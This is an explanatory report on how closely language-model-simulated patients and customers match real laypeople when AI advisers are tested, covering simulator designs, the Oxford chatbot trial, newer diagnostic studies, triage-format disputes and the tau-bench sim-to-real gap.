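# How closely language-model-simulated patients and clients match real laypeople

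## How simulated patients and clients are built, and which people they are compared with

Developers of AI systems that give medical, psychological, legal or financial advice often test them by having a second language model play the person seeking help. This second model is called a *simulated patient* or, in therapy, law and finance, a *simulated client*. The model, its instructions and the case information form the *simulator*, and the system under test is the *adviser*. The two exchange messages until a stopping rule is met, and then a person or a third model scores the adviser's conclusions.

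Older tests gave the adviser a complete written case and a list of answers to choose from. A conversation is harder because the adviser has to find out what is wrong from someone who reveals it a little at a time. Whether an adviser's score in a simulated conversation holds for ordinary users depends on how closely the simulated patient behaves like a layperson, meaning someone without professional training in the field they ask about.

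Simulated patients are appealing partly because they are cheap. Clinical courses have long used *standardised patients*, people trained to portray a case consistently, but Sabour, Ng and Huang (2026) point out in *PatientHub* that these actors are costly and that a varied cast is hard to assemble. In their comparison of simulated therapy clients, a session cost between 5 and 15 cents in model fees. A developer can also rerun the same client after every change to the adviser. Sabour and colleagues sent 50 client profiles both to a competent therapist model and to one written to be dismissive and invalidating, which would be hard to justify with 50 depressed people.

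Developers have few alternatives to simulated patients when they test advice for emergencies. Researchers cannot arrange for a stroke to happen during a study, and an adviser that tells a real person with crushing chest pain to rest does harm before they can record the error. Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI*, make a related point about groups that would be slow or ethically complex to recruit. They ran 500 simulated conversations with a decision aid for choosing antidepressants.

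Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), published on 22 October alongside a paper in *Science*, reports a strong result on simulated cases. The company's system, MAI-DxO, has a language model play a panel of doctors who debate what to ask and which tests to order. It correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians with access to reference works, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*. On 325 emergency-department cases, the system scored 80.3% and the physicians 46.8%. Inc. Russia noted that the comparison did not include specialists, who would normally take over cases as hard as the journal's.

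No simulated layperson took part either. A separate AI agent supplied the details from existing records, according to *Microsoft says its AI shows ‘higher diagnostic accuracy’ than doctors in tests* (2026). *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes this agent, called the "gatekeeper", in an earlier version of the test. The gatekeeper had the full case file, gave scan and laboratory results as well as history, and answered in clinical language. The result is good evidence that MAI-DxO chooses questions and tests well when the answers are accurate and clearly worded, but it doesn't show how the system would do with a person who forgets when the pain began.

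### One simulated consultation, step by step

In *MOBAYES*, Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues (2026) ran a test in which a simulated patient talks with the adviser. They took each *scenario*, the written case, from DDxPlus, a collection of about 1.3 million synthetic patient records covering 49 diseases and 314 symptoms and other features. They used 100 patients for the main comparison.

Kesmen and colleagues then put the record into a *role prompt*, the standing instructions that tell a model whom to play. They took the prompt from PatientSim, a published simulator that adds a personality and a manner of speaking to the medical facts. For the main results, they used its plain, cooperative persona.

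During the conversation, the adviser keeps a probability for each disease and updates it after each reply. At every turn it picks the question with the highest expected information gain, meaning the one likely to narrow the list of diseases most. A language model words the question, the simulated patient replies, and the adviser converts the reply into a coded finding with a confidence weight. "I think I had a fever" therefore changes the probabilities less than a plain yes.

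Under the stopping rule, the adviser must first ask a minimum number of questions. After that, it commits to a diagnosis as soon as one disease's probability reaches a set threshold. If no disease has reached the threshold after the maximum number of questions, the adviser abstains.

The adviser's score depends on how the researchers treat those abstentions. If an adviser commits to a diagnosis for 80 of 100 patients and gets 60 right, its accuracy is 60% over all patients and 75% over the cases it committed to. Kesmen and colleagues report both measures.

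Stopping rules also determine whether a simulated patient can leave. In the therapy comparison by Sabour and colleagues, sessions ran for up to 15 turns, and only one simulator, CARS, could end a session itself. It left the dismissive therapist after an average of 5.1 turns. The other simulators stayed, although many people would have walked out on that therapist.

### What reaches the patient's side

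A layperson knows some of the facts, few of the technical words and usually not the answer. A simulator can hold all of them.

The simulated patient's instructions give it every relevant symptom from the case record, already separated from the irrelevant sensations that a sick person has to sort through. In the DDxPlus test, Kesmen and colleagues also built the adviser's medical knowledge from other records in the same collection, so the adviser asked about the same catalogue of features that the patients' records used.

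Prompts for simulated patients can supply the facts of a case in clinical wording. *DischargeBench* (2026), a test of AI systems that explain care to patients leaving hospital, uses a role prompt with fields for chief complaint, primary diagnosis, reason for admission and medication. The same prompt tells the model not to use clinical language or volunteer anything the adviser has not asked about, so the model has to translate the hospital terms in its prompt into everyday speech. Shawon and colleagues' simulator translates in a separate step, selecting a numbered fact such as "Individual Psychotherapy" and rewriting it as "talked to someone" before composing the reply. *ClinTutor-R1* (2025), a system for teaching clinical students, requires its simulated patient to open with a statement copied from the case file, so the patient's first words are the case author's own.

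The prompt can also contain the expected answer. The *DischargeBench* prompt includes the diagnosis, which is defensible because someone going home from hospital has normally heard it, but in a test of diagnosis the same line would give the simulated patient the answer. Microsoft's gatekeeper was given the final diagnosis and told not to reveal it. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies, flagged eight as potentially problematic, and concluded that none had leaked the diagnosis.

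That review is reassuring about open hints, but the gatekeeper could still hint at the diagnosis through the results it made up for tests that the published case did not mention. Nori and colleagues sensibly had it make up these results because, in pilot studies, the reply "Not Available" had shown the doctors and models which lines of inquiry were off track. But a model that knows the diagnosis and must invent a blood result consistent with it may produce one that points to the diagnosis more clearly than the real patient's result would have.

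### Simulator designs

The simplest design is a persona of about one line. *Patient-Ψ* (Wang, Milani and colleagues, 2024) used something close to this as a baseline, giving GPT-4 only a general description of patients with depression or anxiety. The model fills in everything else from its training, including what such a patient is supposed to sound like.

A simulated patient's medical facts can be fixed by giving the model a full case record. Shawon and colleagues built their records from the health data of 58,446 people with major depression in All of Us, an American research programme, and selected features relevant to how patients respond to antidepressants. They then added a level of health literacy and a style of engagement (cooperative, distracted or adversarial) to each record. A prompted model still generates what the patient says, although the medical content can be traced to patients'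 records.

Wang and colleagues' simulator, Patient-Ψ, specifies the client's thinking with a diagram from cognitive behavioural therapy. The diagram links a person's history and core beliefs (for example, of being unlovable) to the rules they live by, their coping strategies, and the thoughts, emotions and behaviour that a particular situation sets off. Two clinical psychologists created 106 such diagrams for new cases they invented from GPT-4 Turbo's summaries of therapy transcripts, so the cases are only indirectly based on human clients. Each simulated client also gets one of six conversational styles: plain, upset, verbose, reserved, tangential or eager to please.

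According to *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), each PatientSim persona combines a personality, a level of language proficiency, good or poor recall of medical history, and a degree of confusion. A disoriented patient with poor recall may leave out important information until the adviser asks the right question. Even so, *Think Like a Doctor* (2026) found that PatientSim's patients often gave enough detail for a diagnosis, and that clinicians judged a deliberately vaguer version more realistic. A headline score obtained with the plain, cooperative persona, like the one in *MOBAYES*, does not reflect the forgetful or distrustful patients that PatientSim can also simulate.

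Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on examples of how such people talk. Sabour and colleagues knew of only one fine-tuned simulator in mental health, Eeyore, a small model trained with expert feedback to portray depression. The effect on style is large. When the simulators worked from the same cases and talked to the same competent therapist, Eeyore's replies averaged about 15 tokens (word fragments), compared with 86 for Patient-Ψ and 97 for MindVoyager, which uses several cooperating models. Two research groups could therefore test the same adviser on "simulated clients with depression" in very different conversations.

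### The people used for comparison

Papers often use "real patients" to mean any humans they compare with simulated ones. The phrase covers four groups, which differ widely in how closely they resemble people who are ill and asking for help.

The most realistic comparison group is people who actually have the problem. They noticed the symptoms themselves, describe them in their own words, and have something to lose. Inc. Russia reported that in October 2026 Google and the Beth Israel medical centre published a study in *The Lancet* that tested AMIE, Google's diagnostic AI, in actual urgent-care visits while doctors watched in real time. Only studies of this kind can show what people leave out because they are embarrassed or don't realise it matters. However, these studies are hard to control. Two advisers cannot see the same patient in the same state, the correct diagnosis may stay uncertain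 for weeks, and the supervision needed for safety may change how people talk.

Lay role-players read a scenario and consult the adviser as though the case were their own. The researcher knows the right answer in advance, and hundreds of people can attempt the same case. Role-players use a layperson's vocabulary and judgment about what to mention, but they do not have the illness. Someone who has read the words "sudden severe headache" has been given the relevant fact and a phrase for it, which a person in pain has not. A difference between role-players and simulated patients is therefore solid evidence that the simulator departs from untrained people handling the same text. It is weaker evidence about how the simulator differs from sick people, and it could overstate or understate that difference, since fear makes some people more thorough and others less.

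Student role-players usually come from medicine, nursing or social work. They are easy to recruit, and comparing a simulator with them can show whether it is at least as useful as the classroom exercise it might replace. This is a low standard, because the mental health experts whom Wang and colleagues interviewed considered role-play between trainees unrealistic. Students also know which facts a clinician wants to hear, so they are a poor guide to what a layperson would say unprompted.

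Standardised patients are the furthest from real patients because they follow a script. Their performances can still be very convincing, and an actor with no clinical education may well sound more like a layperson than a final-year medical student does. Standardised patients are trained to give every examinee the same case, with the same facts released under the same conditions. This makes them well suited to checking whether a clinician or an adviser asks the right questions, but unsuitable for measuring how much patients vary, because the training removes that variation. Some simulators imitate these actors directly. The role prompt in *ClinTutor-R1*, for example, casts the language model as a specialist in playing standardised patients. Even if such a model matched a human actor perfectly, its likeness to real patients would still be unknown.

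### Three meanings of fidelity

*Fidelity* is how closely simulated behaviour matches that of the people it represents. Researchers use the word for plausible transcripts, matching populations and matching scores, but evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

Plausibility is the easiest to test. Wang and colleagues had 20 mental health practitioners talk to Patient-Ψ and to the GPT-4 baseline. The practitioners rated Patient-Ψ closer to the patients they knew, by a margin very unlikely to be chance, but they judged from memory because the study did not compare the simulated transcripts with real ones. Other checks test whether the simulator followed its instructions. Shawon and colleagues found that theirs expressed 96.6% of 8,210 medical concepts accurately, which shows that it was faithful to the record but does not test how closely it resembled real people. Language models are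 cheaper judges than clinicians, but Sabour and colleagues warn that the models' ratings of realism can differ from expert ratings or even reverse them. The model judge in their study rated Eeyore's terse replies as less natural than MindVoyager's long ones, though it is unclear whether depressed people would agree.

A set of simulated patients can be unrealistic even if each transcript is believable, for example if a thousand patients all remember the exact day their cough began. *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026) names oversharing and too little diversity as the most common problems of simulated patients. A reader of single transcripts will easily miss the lack of diversity. To detect it, researchers need to compare the simulated patients with a sample of people on the same cases, looking at the whole distribution,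 including the spread, of how many facts they mention, how long their messages are, and how often they object.

A developer usually needs an adviser to score the same with simulated users as with real people. The difference between the two scores is the *sim-to-real gap*. Measuring it means testing the same adviser on the same scenarios with both kinds of user, as in the University of Oxford trial that compared members of the public with simulated patients. The antidepressant study by Shawon and colleagues gives an idea of how large the gap could be. When their decision aid matched a simulated patient's description to medical concepts, it ranked the correct concept first 81.9% of the time if the patient had proficient health literacy, and 47.6% if literacy was limited. With the same adviser and the same medical facts, the average would be about 73% if three quarters of a test population were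 proficient and the rest had limited literacy, and about 56% if the proportions were reversed.

Scores can also agree by accident, if a simulated patient both discloses too much and misunderstands too much and the two errors cancel. A match with one adviser may not hold with another. An adviser that asks more follow-up questions would recover facts that forgetful people leave out, but would gain little from simulated patients who had volunteered those facts. The gap between real and simulated scores would then change even though the simulator had stayed the same.

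## Accuracy with simulated patients and with members of the public

In the University of Oxford trial, the advisers looked much more useful with simulated patients than with members of the public. A developer who had tested them only with simulated patients would have concluded that they helped people work out what was wrong, but members of the public did better at this without them.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The control group could use any source, and most typed the symptoms into a search engine, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. The participants were lay role-players, and CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots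 is frequently wrong, study shows* reports that most had no medical training.

Doctors helped write ten scenarios, from a common cold to a life-threatening bleed. Each gave the symptoms, along with relevant and irrelevant details of the person's life and medical history. In one that VentureBeat describes, a 20-year-old engineering student gets a crippling headache on a night out. It hurts him to look down, an important clue. The scenario also includes distractions: he drinks regularly, shares an apartment with six friends and has just finished stressful exams. The doctors all agreed that he had a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed in the space around the brain, and needed to go to an emergency department at once.

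Participants in the chatbot groups had to consult the chatbot at least once and could use it as often as they liked. All participants then said what condition might explain the symptoms and where the patient should seek help. The second answer is the *disposition*, the level of care chosen, from self-care to an ambulance. Both answers measure what the participant concluded, which may differ from what the chatbot told them.

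### The results

The figures for conditions count different things, and press reports often quote them side by side without saying so.

| What the researchers counted | Share with a relevant condition | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | All three models together |
| GPT-4o's replies in conversations with people | 65.7% | One model |
| Simulated participants' final answers | 60.7% | Average across the three models |
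| Control group's final answers | 47.0% | One group of people |
| Chatbot users' final answers | 34.5% at most | Highest of the three groups |

Simulated participants outscored people by at least 26 percentage points. The difference between the averages may be larger, because none of the three chatbot groups scored above 34.5%.

The gap is large enough to reverse the comparison with the control group. People who used the chatbots did at least 12 points worse than the controls, 47.0% of whom succeeded with a search engine or their own judgment. The simulated score of 60.7% makes the chatbots look about 14 points better than those methods. Comparing simulated patients with human controls isn't strictly fair, but a developer with a published figure for search engines and a cheap simulator would be tempted to do it.

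The chatbots made little difference to how often participants chose the right level of care. heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* puts all four groups at around 43%, and no chatbot group exceeded 44.2%. The models themselves were weak at this task, choosing correctly in only 56.3% of cases on average even when given the full scenario. Danielle Bitterman, who studies how patients use AI at Mass General Brigham, suggested to the *New York Times*, whose report CNA carried, that models learn mainly from textbooks and case reports and see much less of the free-form judgment that doctors develop through experience.

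Bean and colleagues also tried to predict when a model would fail with people by using tests that need no human participants. According to heise, models scored higher on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, than they did with people in 26 of 30 comparisons, and exam scores above 80% sometimes went with results below 20% among users. Simulated users did not predict the failures either. This is a more serious problem for simulation than the 26-point overestimate, because a developer could correct a constant error by subtracting it, but not an error that changes from case to case.

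### Where the correct answers disappeared

A person can miss the correct answer because their description of the case never leads the chatbot to the right condition, or because the chatbot names the condition and the person doesn't use it. The 65.7% figure distinguishes between these two failures.

Models that read the full scenario named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time, and GPT-4o did so in 65.7% of its conversations with people. Accuracy therefore fell by about 29 points while people described the case and GPT-4o responded. People's final answers were right at most 34.5% of the time, so accuracy fell by at least another 31 points after GPT-4o had named a relevant condition. When GPT-4o named one, no more than about 53% of people gave a relevant condition as their answer.

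The 29 points are approximate because 94.9% covers all three models, and GPT-4o's own score on the full scenarios may have been slightly different. The 31 points are a minimum. GPT-4o was not unusual, as heise reports that the models named a correct condition in 65% to 73% of conversations.

Commentators have often mistaken the participants' accuracy for the chatbots' accuracy. Salisbury (2026), in *AI medical chatbots*, a column for *The BMJ*, wrote that chatbots reach the right diagnosis in only 35% of cases when they deal with real people. That figure is for the participants' answers, and the chatbots named the right condition about twice as often.

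One participant's message shows how the first loss happens. Given the gallstones scenario, this person told Command R+ about "severe stomach pains lasting up to an hour" that could cause vomiting and seemed to coincide with a takeaway. The message was accurate, and someone with a sore stomach would naturally mention the takeaway, but it left out where the pain was and how often it came. Command R+ suggested indigestion, and the participant gave that as the answer.

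But Command R+ could have asked where the pain was. Andrew Bean, the trial's lead author, raised a similar point to the *New York Times*, asking whether it is the user's responsibility to know which symptoms to highlight or partly the model's to know what to ask. The 29-point loss is best read as the result of both people's and chatbots' failings.

Small differences in wording mattered too. Two participants with the haemorrhage scenario both told GPT-4o about a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One described having "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o correctly told them to seek immediate medical attention. The other described a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested a migraine and rest in a dark, quiet room. Science News notes that this advice might kill the patient. Both phrases are natural ways to describe a bad headache, but only the first conveys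 the sudden onset that doctors treat as a warning sign of a bleed.

The team studied around 30 conversations in detail, according to Newsmax's *Study* (2026), which carried a Reuters report. About half of the mistakes appeared to come from users, according to CNA. In other conversations, the chatbot misinterpreted what users told it or made something up, such as an emergency number with too few digits. Thirty conversations are too few to estimate reliably what share of the errors came from users and what share from the chatbot. The 65.7% figure is better evidence of how much was lost at each point, because it covers all of GPT-4o's conversations.

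The later loss has had less attention, perhaps because no single message illustrates it as clearly. A GP who took part in the research writes in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that chatbots often mentioned the relevant diagnosis somewhere in the conversation, but participants did not always notice or remember it. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* adds that replies often mixed good and bad information. Someone who reads that a headache might be a migraine, a tension headache or, rarely, a bleed has to choose between them, which requires some of the medical knowledge they wanted from the chatbot.

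### The simulator's instructions

VentureBeat quotes the short prompt for the simulated participants. The prompt told a separate model that it was a patient who had to assess its symptoms from the scenario with help from an AI model. The model had to put the scenario's terms into "layman language", keep its questions or statements "reasonably short", and avoid using medical knowledge or inventing symptoms.

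These instructions are sensible, and many developers would write similar ones, but most of them concern how a patient sounds. The model was not told to forget where the pain was, mention the takeaway meal first, or lose track of a diagnosis halfway through a long reply. A model can describe every symptom in a scenario in short, everyday sentences and still give far more information than the participant with gallstones did. The ban on medical knowledge is also difficult to enforce, because the model has to decide what to mention first and its training on medical text probably influences that decision.

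It is less clear why the simulated participants did better. The 60.7% figure is based on their final answers, so it could reflect fuller descriptions, better use of the replies, or both. Salisbury makes the plausible assumption that the descriptions explain it, because real patients don't give all their relevant symptoms in the opening sentence, and they add distracting details because they can't tell what is important.

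The chatbots named a relevant condition in 65% to 73% of their conversations with people, so simulated patients could also have scored 60.7% by describing the case no better than people did but reliably copying a relevant condition out of the reply. If that explanation is right, a developer who responded to the Oxford result by making simulated patients more forgetful would be correcting the wrong fault.

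Many simulated tests don't measure what the patient concludes from the advice. The *MOBAYES* test and Microsoft's test of MAI-DxO, for example, both scored the adviser's diagnosis instead. If the Oxford team had scored its human conversations this way, the chatbots would have got between 65% and 73%, and the trial would have attracted much less notice. The size of the gap between simulated and real patients therefore depends on whether researchers score the adviser's conclusion or the patient's.

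### Role-players and people who are ill

The participants were not ill, and Ethan Goh of Stanford University told the *New York Times* that people may use a chatbot differently when they ask about their own health. *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026) similarly says of its own online participants that the stakes are lower in an acted scenario and emotional responses may be weaker.

Ill people have no text to work from, so they might describe their cases worse than the Oxford participants did. Nathalie Volkheimer, a user experience specialist at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, told VentureBeat that someone in blinding pain would not write good prompts.

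An ill person can press on their stomach and report what they feel, while a role-player can only reread the written scenario. This limitation would matter more with an adviser that asks many questions. Ill people also have a strong reason to read the reply carefully, which role-players lack. Real patients may therefore be less likely than role-players to miss a correct answer when the chatbot gives one.

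The 34.5% is therefore a poor estimate of how often sick people would have identified their condition with these chatbots. The comparisons with the control group and with simulated participants are more reliable, because both groups worked from the same texts as the real participants who used the chatbots. The controls had no symptoms either.

Ute Schmid of the University of Bamberg told heise that it was somewhat misleading to say the models did much better "alone", since people with experience of language models had probably written the queries. Her objection is fair, because the 94.9% shows what the models could do with a complete and competent account of the case. Few patients will ever supply one, and some of the 29 points may never have been achievable for laypeople. Her objection doesn't affect the gap between simulated and human participants.

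### Newer advisers and people with symptoms

The three chatbots were state of the art in late 2024. An OpenAI spokesperson told the *New York Times* that the company had since phased out the tested model and that its current models answered health questions significantly better. The spokesperson also said ChatGPT had become roughly six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. The GP in *Business Standard* replies that studies of newer systems in triage (sorting patients by urgency) suggest the same problems remain.

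The models already named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when they had the full text, so better medical knowledge alone would not have changed the Oxford result much. More follow-up questions or clearer answers could change it. Two studies with newer models and people who had real symptoms provide evidence on follow-up questions.

Between June 2025 and April 2026, *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested an adviser built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Through the Fitbit app, 13,917 people in the United States described their own symptoms to one of five versions, assigned at random. The baseline version behaved much like an ordinary chatbot and let the user lead. The other four interviewed the user, asking either the standard questions doctors learn for taking a history or questions the model chose.

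The interviewing versions were 28% more accurate on average than the baseline. Accuracy did not differ significantly between versions that used the doctors' questions (77.5%) and those that chose their own (72.1%). These results strongly support Bean's suggestion that the adviser should share the work of description.

SymptomAI's overall score of 77.7% should not be compared with Oxford's 34.5%. Breda and colleagues counted a success when the adviser's list of five possibilities contained the diagnosis that the user said a clinician had given them. They did not score what users concluded from the list. The closest Oxford figure is the 65% to 73% of conversations in which a chatbot named a correct condition, but it is only roughly comparable because the illnesses and scoring rules were different.

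The score also leaves out many conversations, because only 1,228 of the 13,917 participants had a reported diagnosis that the team could use. The team excluded conversations in which the user wrote fewer than ten words in total or which a model judged to contain too little information for any medical assessment. These exclusions were reasonable for a study of diagnostic reasoning, but they removed the people who described their symptoms worst, whom simulated patients are least likely to resemble.

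Breda and colleagues cite the Oxford trial as a reason to test advisers on real users, and they attribute its fall in accuracy from 94.9% to 34.5% largely to incomplete or misrepresented information. That accounts for only about half of the fall. An interview can recover symptoms that people forgot to mention, but it can't make them recognise the right condition in a list of five.

The other study, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), tested Google's AMIE and was later published in *The Lancet*. In it, 100 patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent-care appointment in Boston. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 models and took a full history before offering any diagnosis. The supervising physicians never had to stop a chat for safety reasons.

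For the 98 patients who went on to see a clinician, Brodeur and colleagues established a final diagnosis from medical records eight weeks later. The final diagnosis was in AMIE's list of up to seven candidates for 88 patients (90%), in the top three for 73 (75%), and in first place for 55 (56%). These are good results with real patients, but they depend heavily on how many candidates are counted. The researchers did not measure which diagnosis the patients themselves would have picked.

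The patients were also easier to serve than the general public. Clinic staff had already sent emergencies elsewhere, and the study excluded pregnancy, mental health problems and anyone without a computer. Just over half reported high health literacy. For 52 of the 98, the final diagnosis was a clinician's judgment with no confirming test. The clinicians had received AMIE's transcript and list before the visit, and although not all of them read these, some of the agreement may reflect AMIE's influence on the diagnoses used to score it.

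Two patients had to leave the study because their chats with AMIE revealed that they wanted to discuss a different complaint from the one the clinic had booked them in for. The new complaint was related to pregnancy in one case and mental health in the other. A simulated patient built from the booking record would have talked about the complaint on the record.

Google also ran a larger trial with people preparing for real appointments. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), 5,960 adults on the Google Health App were offered either a plain chatbot or one of two structured assistants. Users of the structured assistants more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask. Those outcomes are worthwhile, but a person can feel well prepared and still be wrong about their condition.

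A Chinese trial comes closer to the Oxford design. Veeva's *The diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration* describes randomising laypeople to DeepSeek or an ordinary search engine to test whether they could diagnose common illnesses and choose the right care. The plan also compares people using the model with the model alone, the comparison that exposed the problem in Oxford. The registry entry for *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* gives an enrolment of 6,360, nearly five times Oxford's, and a completion date of July 2025.

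Neither Breda's team nor Brodeur's ran simulated patients through the same test, so their results don't show how large the gap between simulated patients and real people is now. The 26-point gap was measured with three models from late 2024 and one simulator prompt. An adviser that asks good questions should narrow the gap, because real people have more information they haven't yet shared than simulated patients do. A more capable model in the patient's role could widen it by describing the case more completely and reading the replies more carefully.

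### Test format as a rival explanation

Some poor results for medical chatbots may come from how researchers ask the questions. This argument has centred on ChatGPT Health, a consumer product that OpenAI launched in January 2026. A team led by Ashwin Ramaswamy wrote 60 scenarios across 21 specialties and ran each under 16 conditions, changing details such as the patient's race or whether someone played down the symptoms. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, across the 960 interactions ChatGPT Health under-triaged more than half of the emergencies, meaning it recommended less urgent care than they needed. In one asthma scenario, it identified early signs of respiratory failure but still advised waiting.

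The researchers submitted complete written cases and used no members of the public or simulated patients. The result therefore can't show that the communication failures in the Oxford trial persist in newer products, though it could show that the advice itself is unsafe.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) dispute even that in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. Ramaswamy's prompt required the system to choose a letter from A to D, use only the information in the message and ask no questions. The 51.6% under-triage rate for emergencies comes from 33 errors in 64 answers to only four written cases. Two cases described asthma and two described diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. The asthma cases accounted for 28 of the 33 errors.

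Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran the basic version of all 60 cases through six other recent models and varied the format while keeping the facts constant. On the four emergency cases, the models under-triaged 17% of the time with the original prompt. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's voice and let the models answer freely, the rate rose to 50%. It fell to 21% when the models had to answer the same rewritten cases with a single letter.

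Most of the difference in results seems to come from how the researchers sorted written advice into categories. Every free-text answer that counted as under-triage told the patient to get care the same day, often with instructions to go to an emergency department if a glucose reading was high or the breathing got worse. The two models that judged the answers classified this advice as "within 24–48 hours". Across all 60 cases, 60% of the free-text answers made more urgent care depend on something the patient had to check or report, and 37% asked the patient a question, but the test ended before anyone could reply.

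Answer format can raise or lower the score. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers but in only 4 of 25 when it had to answer with a letter. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 25 to 0, while two Claude models recommended emergency care all 25 times in both formats. Fraile Navarro and colleagues first concluded that natural conversation restores triage accuracy, but they dropped that claim after the larger experiment, in which free-text answers to the rewritten cases scored slightly lower overall than answers to the original prompt (78.7% against 81.8%).

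Their reply makes the 51.6% a weak estimate of what happens when people use ChatGPT Health, but it doesn't show that the product is safe. They didn't test ChatGPT Health itself, and they acknowledge that their design can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how the judges scored it.

This criticism does little to weaken the Oxford result for conditions. The chatbots there replied in free text over as many turns as the user wanted. Restrictions on their answers can't explain the 26-point difference between people and simulated participants, because both groups used the same chatbots. Scoring could still explain a small part of the difference if people's answers were harder to match to the doctors' list than a language model's.

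The dispositions are more open to dispute because they too reduce a judgment about urgency to one of a few categories, and doctors disagree about where the lines fall. A physician who reviewed 15 contested answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues chose a level of care within the test's accepted range for only six. The Oxford doctors agreed among themselves, but another panel might have drawn some lines differently, so part of the models' low score of 56.3% may be due to the answer key.

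The rewritten cases also help explain why the Oxford simulator fell short. They kept every fact and changed only the voice, and models answering with a single letter did slightly better on them than on the originals (84.4% against 81.8%). Everyday language therefore seems to be little obstacle for recent models when the information is complete. A simulated patient told to use lay language reproduces a difference in wording that may matter little, but not real people's omissions, which matter more.

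Putting a case into a patient's voice without changing its substance is harder than it looks. A language model wrote the 60 patient-style versions under instructions to add and remove nothing, but a physician had to replace eight because they altered the content or the urgency. Four had softened the cues that made the case sound urgent. A simulated patient does the same kind of rewriting at every turn, usually with no physician checking.

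Fraile Navarro and colleagues want future tests to let the adviser ask questions and receive answers from a script written in advance, so that no language model plays the patient. This would remove the single-message restriction without introducing an overly helpful simulated patient. However, it would not test whether a person can pick the right condition out of a long reply, the step at which GPT-4o's users in the Oxford trial lost at least 31 points.

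## Simulated and human customers in service tasks, and the evidence from law and finance

Two studies of customer service replaced simulated users with people while keeping the tasks and the adviser the same. Medical researchers can rarely arrange this. The Oxford trial did, but it tried only one simulator prompt. Volunteers can also act out a customer's problem, such as returning a lamp, more convincingly than a medical emergency, such as a stroke.

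Both studies used τ-bench, a test in which the adviser handles requests for an airline or an online shop. The customer, normally a language model, works from written instructions, for example to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches. The adviser can look up and change records but has to follow company policy. At the end, a program checks whether the database is exactly as it should be.

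### 451 people and 31 simulators

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 lay adults in the United States to play customers in 165 tasks. Three different people attempted each task, always with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the adviser. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers.

The adviser completed 63.6% of the tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. A developer who chose that simulator would have overstated the adviser's success by about 14 percentage points.

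In one retail task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the adviser asked for a name and postcode, the human playing the customer typed only those, and later answered a question about the order with "I am not sure". The conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, replied in full sentences, said immediately that it had no order number, specified which item to return and how to refund it, and finished in three turns.

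Zhou and colleagues measured such differences on four dimensions. *Communication style* includes politeness and message length, and *information pattern* is how much the customer reveals per message and how early. *Clarification* covers questions, hedging and expressions of certainty, while *error reaction* covers frustration, accusations and changes of approach. For each feature, they compared the simulator's figure, M, with the human figure, H, using the Sørensen–Dice coefficient:

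Dice = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

Identical figures score 100. The score for a dimension is the average across its features. GPT-4o's rates give an idea of the scale:

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o | Dice score for these rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% | 6.7 |
| Polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% | 47.6 |
| Expression of uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% | 66.7 |
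| Change of approach | 8.4% | 19.1% | 61.1 |

The coefficient ignores direction, so a simulator scores 66.7 whether it hedges twice as often as people or half as often. It also compares averages, so a simulator could score 100 on politeness by making every customer polite in 15.3% of messages, even if some real customers are polite in most of their messages and others in none. The error-reaction scores are the least trustworthy because the researchers counted words across whole conversations without checking whether words such as "ugh" came after a mistake by the adviser.

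The team also averaged six scores into a *User-Sim Index* from 0 to 100. Four are the behavioural dimensions. The fifth reflects how closely the adviser's success with the simulator matched its success with people, and the sixth how closely automatic ratings of the adviser matched human ones. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, reached 76.0, with component scores ranging from 45.1 for communication style to 88.1 for matching the adviser's success. People scored 92.7 when the researchers compared one group of participants with another, which is a realistic ceiling for simulators.

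More capable models did not reliably simulate customers more faithfully. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, lower than the far smaller Qwen2.5-7B at 69.5. OpenAI's models were the exception, as their scores tended to rise with general capability, from 62.1 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1. Developers can't assume that upgrading the model behind the simulated customer will make a test more realistic.

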